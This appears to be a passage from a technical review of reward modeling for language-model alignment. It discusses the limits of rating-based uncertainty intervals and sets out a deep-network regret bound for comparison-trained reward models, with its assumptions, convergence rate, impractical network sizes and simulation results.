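| HelpSteer | 0.543 | 0.395 | 0.369 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.794 | 0.632 | 0.607 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.985 | 0.881 | 0.863 |

The method needs ratings instead of comparisons. Its intervals partly reflect disagreement among those ratings, which more data would not remove. During training, the policy also produces answers unlike the held-out ones, so the coverage guarantee may fail when it is most needed. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this risk and focus their experiments on fixed datasets.

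### A guarantee without a Gaussian process

A system that only needs to pick the best answer can do without error bars. For that case, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, bound the regret of a network trained on comparisons without using a GP or the NTK. Regret here is the average true reward lost by choosing the answer that the network scores highest. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

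- The true reward is bounded and has smoothness s, which roughly means that it has s well-behaved derivatives.
- There is a fixed set of possible answers, and the data contain enough comparisons to link them all.
- Judges' answers depend on the reward difference, as in the Bradley–Terry model.
- The network has the prescribed width and depth, and its weights maximize the likelihood exactly.
- Near-ties between the best answer and its rivals are rare, to a degree measured by a number α between 0 and 1.

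With N comparisons and d input variables, the regret then shrinks roughly as N to the power −s/[(d + 2s)(3 − 2α)]. For d = 10 and s = 2, halving the bound takes about two million times as many comparisons when α is near 0, but only 128 times as many when α is near 1, so the bound falls much faster when preferences are clear. The bound covers the average loss over many prompts and gives no error bar for any single answer.

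The prescribed networks are far from practical. For d = 10, s = 2 and 16,384 comparisons, the formulas give a width of about one million and a depth of 48,384 layers. The assumption of an exact fit is also strong, because an unrestricted network has no exact maximum when the comparisons are separable.

Much smaller networks did well in simulations by Luo and colleagues, who used 16,384 training comparisons and ten input variables, and varied the width from 4 to 4,096 and the depth from 3 to 13. Regret fell and then rose as the networks grew, and a broad range of sizes had close to the lowest regret. In a second experiment, with four layers of width 64, regret increased as they replaced more of the clear preferences with ones close to 50-50.
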